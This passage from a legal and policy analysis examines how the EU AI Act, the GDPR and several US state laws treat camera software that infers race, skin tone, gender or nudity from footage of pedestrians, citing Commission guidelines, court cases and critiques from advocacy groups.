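Skin colour is a harder case. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Act bans a system that claims to infer race from a voice, but not one that sorts people by skin or eye colour. The company could therefore store "Monk tone 8" but not "Black", even if both labels came from the same pixels. This distinction looks easy to exploit, because an advertiser who receives the tones can infer race from them. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the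 EU's Court of Justice might pay more attention to what the tones are used for.

The difference between race and ethnic origin is also unclear. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat inferring ethnic origin as high-risk but not banned, and give the example of airport cameras that infer it from passengers' faces or gait. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses "ethnicity" instead of "race" when it summarises the ban in *Prohibited practices*. The choice of word could decide whether anyone in the EU may use a camera that distinguishes Uyghurs from Han Chinese, like the one Hikvision advertised.

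Software that keeps only totals may still be banned. The Act bans only categorising people individually, but the European Commission gives software that counts people by age, gender or ethnicity as an example of individual categorisation. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, presents the same software as an example of categorising a group, which reverses the Commission's meaning. Under the Commission's interpretation, a shop that counted its visitors by race would break the law even if it deleted every picture immediately.

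### The exception for datasets

The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission explains that developers may need such labels to check that their training data represents every group fairly. Police may also filter suspected child abuse images by gender, age or scars to help identify victims.

As with Mainz's Inference Principle, much then depends on how someone obtained the data. Developers who took pictures from the internet without asking the people in them can't assume they meet the condition.

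The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extends a separate permission to use sensitive data for finding and correcting bias. The permission used to cover only companies that develop high-risk systems, but now also covers companies that use them and companies that develop or use other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias.

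These conditions would suit a test of whether a car's braking software misses dark-skinned pedestrians. But the developer also must not share the data with other parties, which could make it harder for independent auditors to check the result.

### Clothing and nudity

According to the European Commission, sorting people by clothes or accessories is not biometric categorisation. Its later draft gives the example of software that follows a person with a red scarf. The distinction is unclear for gender classifiers, because a neural network can combine hair, body shape, clothes and shoes in a single score. A company could claim that its classifier relies mostly on clothes, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

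The undress label has the same problem. Software that recognises shorts classifies clothing, but software that draws boxes around exposed body parts arguably analyses physical characteristics. The European Commission says in its draft that a tool that scans pictures for illegal or inappropriate content does not categorise that content on the basis of biometric data. If that also applies to nudity detection, the AI Act regulates the undress label least, even though it would probably embarrass the pedestrian more than any other label.

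The Act is much stricter about creating nudity than about detecting it. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards, and anyone who uses a system to make them. The program imagined earlier, which uses street footage to produce a picture of the pedestrian without her clothes, would therefore be illegal even though it uses only visible pixels.

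The same amendment makes nudity detection more useful to companies. The European Union lists content classification and filtering among the safeguards that can stop an image generator from producing such pictures.

### High-risk duties and notices

Systems that are not banned may still be high-risk, in which case their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to the camera under the Commission's two sets of guidelines.

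| What the camera infers | Banned? | High-risk? | Must the company tell people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | yes | – | – |
| Ethnic origin | no, according to the draft | yes | yes |
| Skin tone | no | only if used to infer ethnic origin or another protected attribute | yes |
| Gender | no | no | yes |
| Undress | no | probably not | probably not |

Under the European Commission's draft, inferring gender alone does not make software high-risk, because only attributes protected by Article 9 of the EU's data protection law count, and gender is not one of them. The draft applies this to software that assigns customers a gender to personalise advertising. Software used for a different purpose, such as inferring age and gender to assess the risk posed by people entering the EU, could be high-risk under another rule.

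The amendments postponed the duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs its cameras in 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years if it doesn't significantly change their design.

The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm William Fry notes that it covers biometric categorisation whether or not the system is high-risk. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, gives the example of a system that groups visitors by age. The Act exempts systems the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

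A notice would have helped the visitors to the Canadian shopping centres, who did not know that software in the map displays was estimating their age. But a notice does not give people a choice. A pedestrian who reads the sign on the lamp post may already be on camera, and may have no other way to cross the road.

### When video becomes special-category data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies if someone could identify the pedestrian from the footage, even if the company doesn't know her name. The company needs a legal basis for filming her and for applying any of the three labels, such as a legitimate interest that her own interests do not outweigh. If it monitors public places systematically and on a large scale, it must also assess the risks in advance.

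Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone.

Ordinary video does not automatically fall into these categories, according to *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Footage of someone in a wheelchair, for example, is not special-category data by itself. Article 9 applies if the operator uses footage to infer a protected fact, such as the political opinions of identifiable people on strike.

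The Board also discusses a shop that wants to match its advertisements to customers' age and gender. Article 9 does not apply if the cameras only classify customers without creating templates to identify them, but it applies from the start if the shop stores templates to recognise the same customer at another screen.

Under the GDPR, data about someone's body counts as biometric only if it allows or confirms their unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, so the shop's gender classifier can count as biometric categorisation under the AI Act without using biometric data as the GDPR defines it.

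### Facts revealed indirectly

In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that data can belong to a special category even if it reveals a protected fact only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, and an ethics commission would publish the declaration online. A name is not sensitive in itself, but the Court held that the partner's name belonged to a special category because readers could infer sexual orientation from it.

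This reasoning could affect the camera in two ways. A skin tone can suggest racial or ethnic origin, so it may be special-category data under the GDPR even though the AI Act's ban does not cover it. Someone could also use gender labels to infer sexual orientation if the database records that two women were kissing, much as readers could infer it from a partner's name.

The Court went further in C-252/21, a 2023 case about Meta. It held that Article 9 can apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. The GDPR can therefore cover wrong inferences, unlike the Inference Principle, which assumes that inferences are correct.

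Neither case involved cameras, and if courts applied the reasoning literally to video, almost any footage of a person could count as special-category data, because viewers can infer something about ethnic origin or health from most people's appearance. That would be hard to reconcile with the Board's wheelchair example. A narrower reading would cover the company's stored skin tones but not footage that nobody analyses for such facts.

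If Article 9 does apply, the company cannot easily defend itself by arguing that the pedestrian's skin was visible. Article 9 exempts data that people have "manifestly made public", but the Board says that walking past a camera does not show an intention to make data public. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, similarly note that data is not "manifestly made public" merely because others can access it. This reading is closer to Rumbold and Wilson's view than to Thomson's, since people do not give up protection by accident. The company would probably need explicit consent, which it could hardly get from everyone who crosses the street.

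Explicit consent can make it lawful under the GDPR for software to infer race, but the AI Act's ban has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the GDPR takes priority and asks for further guidance. The European Commission says the ban further restricts what data protection law would otherwise permit. The Commission's reading seems more convincing, because the GDPR doesn't require a company to infer race, so the company can obey both laws by not doing it.

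### American rules on identification

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the rules depend on the state. Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of face geometry, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But it excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour. It probably would not cover the camera's labels, although the software might produce a face scan while generating them.

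In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in Illinois considered whether this law covers scanning for nudity. Mark Martell had uploaded a photo of himself to X, which used Microsoft's PhotoDNA to check pictures for nudity and other prohibited content. PhotoDNA computes a hash, the kind of fingerprint described earlier, and Martell argued that hashing a picture of his face amounted to scanning his face geometry.

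The judge dismissed the complaint, reasoning that producing a unique hash for a photograph does not imply that the software measured anyone's face, and that Martell had not plausibly alleged that X could identify him from the hash. The judge ruled only on the complaint's allegations, so the decision did not establish how PhotoDNA works.

The case also involved matching rather than classification. A nudity classifier analyses what a picture shows, and one that Leu and colleagues tested relied mostly on women's faces. Someone suing over such a classifier might have a better argument that it scans faces, but would still have to address whether the scan could identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that numerical "face signatures" fell outside the Illinois law because they could not identify anyone.

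### American rules on sensitive inferences

Other states regulate sensitive inferences more directly. In California, people can tell a business to limit how it uses sensitive data, such as data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. This right does not apply if the business collects or uses the data without aiming to infer characteristics about people. A shop's ordinary security video might therefore be exempt, but could be covered if the shop used it to infer customers' ethnic origin.

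Under Colorado's privacy rules, which took effect in 2023, a business generally needs consent to make "sensitive data inferences" about someone's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. It doesn't need consent for people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and it deletes the data within 24 hours, shares it with nobody, and uses it only for the disclosed purpose. The lamp-post company could not use this exception because it keeps its labels.

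Colorado's list of sensitive data does not include gender alone, but Oregon and Maryland treat being transgender or non-binary as sensitive. In those states, a gait classifier that labels a transgender woman "male" might therefore raise a legal question that correctly labelling most other people would not. The company would have trouble complying because it does not know in advance which labels will reveal that someone is transgender or non-binary.

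### What each rule tries to prevent

These rules are based on different theories of harm. The table lists the theory that seems to fit each rule best, although lawmakers rarely rely on only one.

| Rule | What triggers it | Harm it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on inferring race | the purpose of the inference | discrimination and loss of dignity |
| AI Act duty to inform people | biometric categorisation | classification without people's knowledge |
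| AI Act ban on generated nudity | an intimate image without consent | sexual abuse and loss of dignity |
| GDPR, Article 9 | data that reveals a protected fact | exposure, and the discrimination it can lead to |
| Illinois's biometric law | a scan of the face or another listed identifier | loss of control over data that can identify someone |
| Colorado's rules | a sensitive inference, especially if kept or shared | profiling and later misuse |

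The AI Act's ban on inferring race departs furthest from the Inference Principle. The European Commission gives the example of someone denied a service because software classifies them as being of a certain race, but the ban applies even if nobody is treated this way. It also applies when the footage is lawful and the inference is correct.

For gender, the law comes closer to Solove's view that how data is used matters more than what type it is. A company can often legally infer a person's gender, but an employer who uses that inference to reject women breaks anti-discrimination law.

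### Are the definitions too narrow?

The digital-rights group Access Now and several allies criticised the draft AI Act's definitions in *Prohibit biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, and any discriminatory biometric categorisation*. The draft used the GDPR's narrower definition of biometric data. The groups warned that a company could sort people by skin colour and claim that the Act did not apply, because skin colour does not identify anyone.

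The final Act largely fixed this by dropping the requirement of unique identification. Their other objections are still relevant. They wanted "categorisation" to include placing people on a numerical scale and gave the Fitzpatrick scale as an example. They also warned that even sorting by hair colour could become a proxy for racial profiling. That worry is more serious now that the Commission has left sorting by skin colour outside the ban, since skin colour is a much better proxy.

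Access Now and its allies also wanted a ban on inferring sex or gender in any setting, and on all biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, workplaces and schools. They argued that even apparently simple gender categories can violate people's rights, especially those of people who do not conform to them. The error rates for transgender and non-binary people support this argument. The EU's data protection authorities had also called for a ban on using biometrics to group people by gender, among other attributes.

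A ban that broad would stop some useful systems. A city could not use cameras to find out whether women avoid a badly lit crossing, even if it deleted every picture immediately. If a witness described a suspect as a woman with light skin, police would have to watch the footage themselves. The European Commission treats an automated search of this kind as biometric categorisation rather than biometric identification, which has stricter rules. A tobacco vending machine in a public place could not estimate buyers' ages to stop children from buying.

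These examples are good reasons not to ban every non-identifying use, but they do not justify keeping the labels, because a record without a name may still be traced to a person. Colorado's conditions address that risk better than a test of whether the software identifies anyone, because they limit how long a business keeps an inference and who receives it. If similar conditions also covered gender and undress, the city could still count women at the crossing, but the lamp-post company could not keep its database without people's consent.
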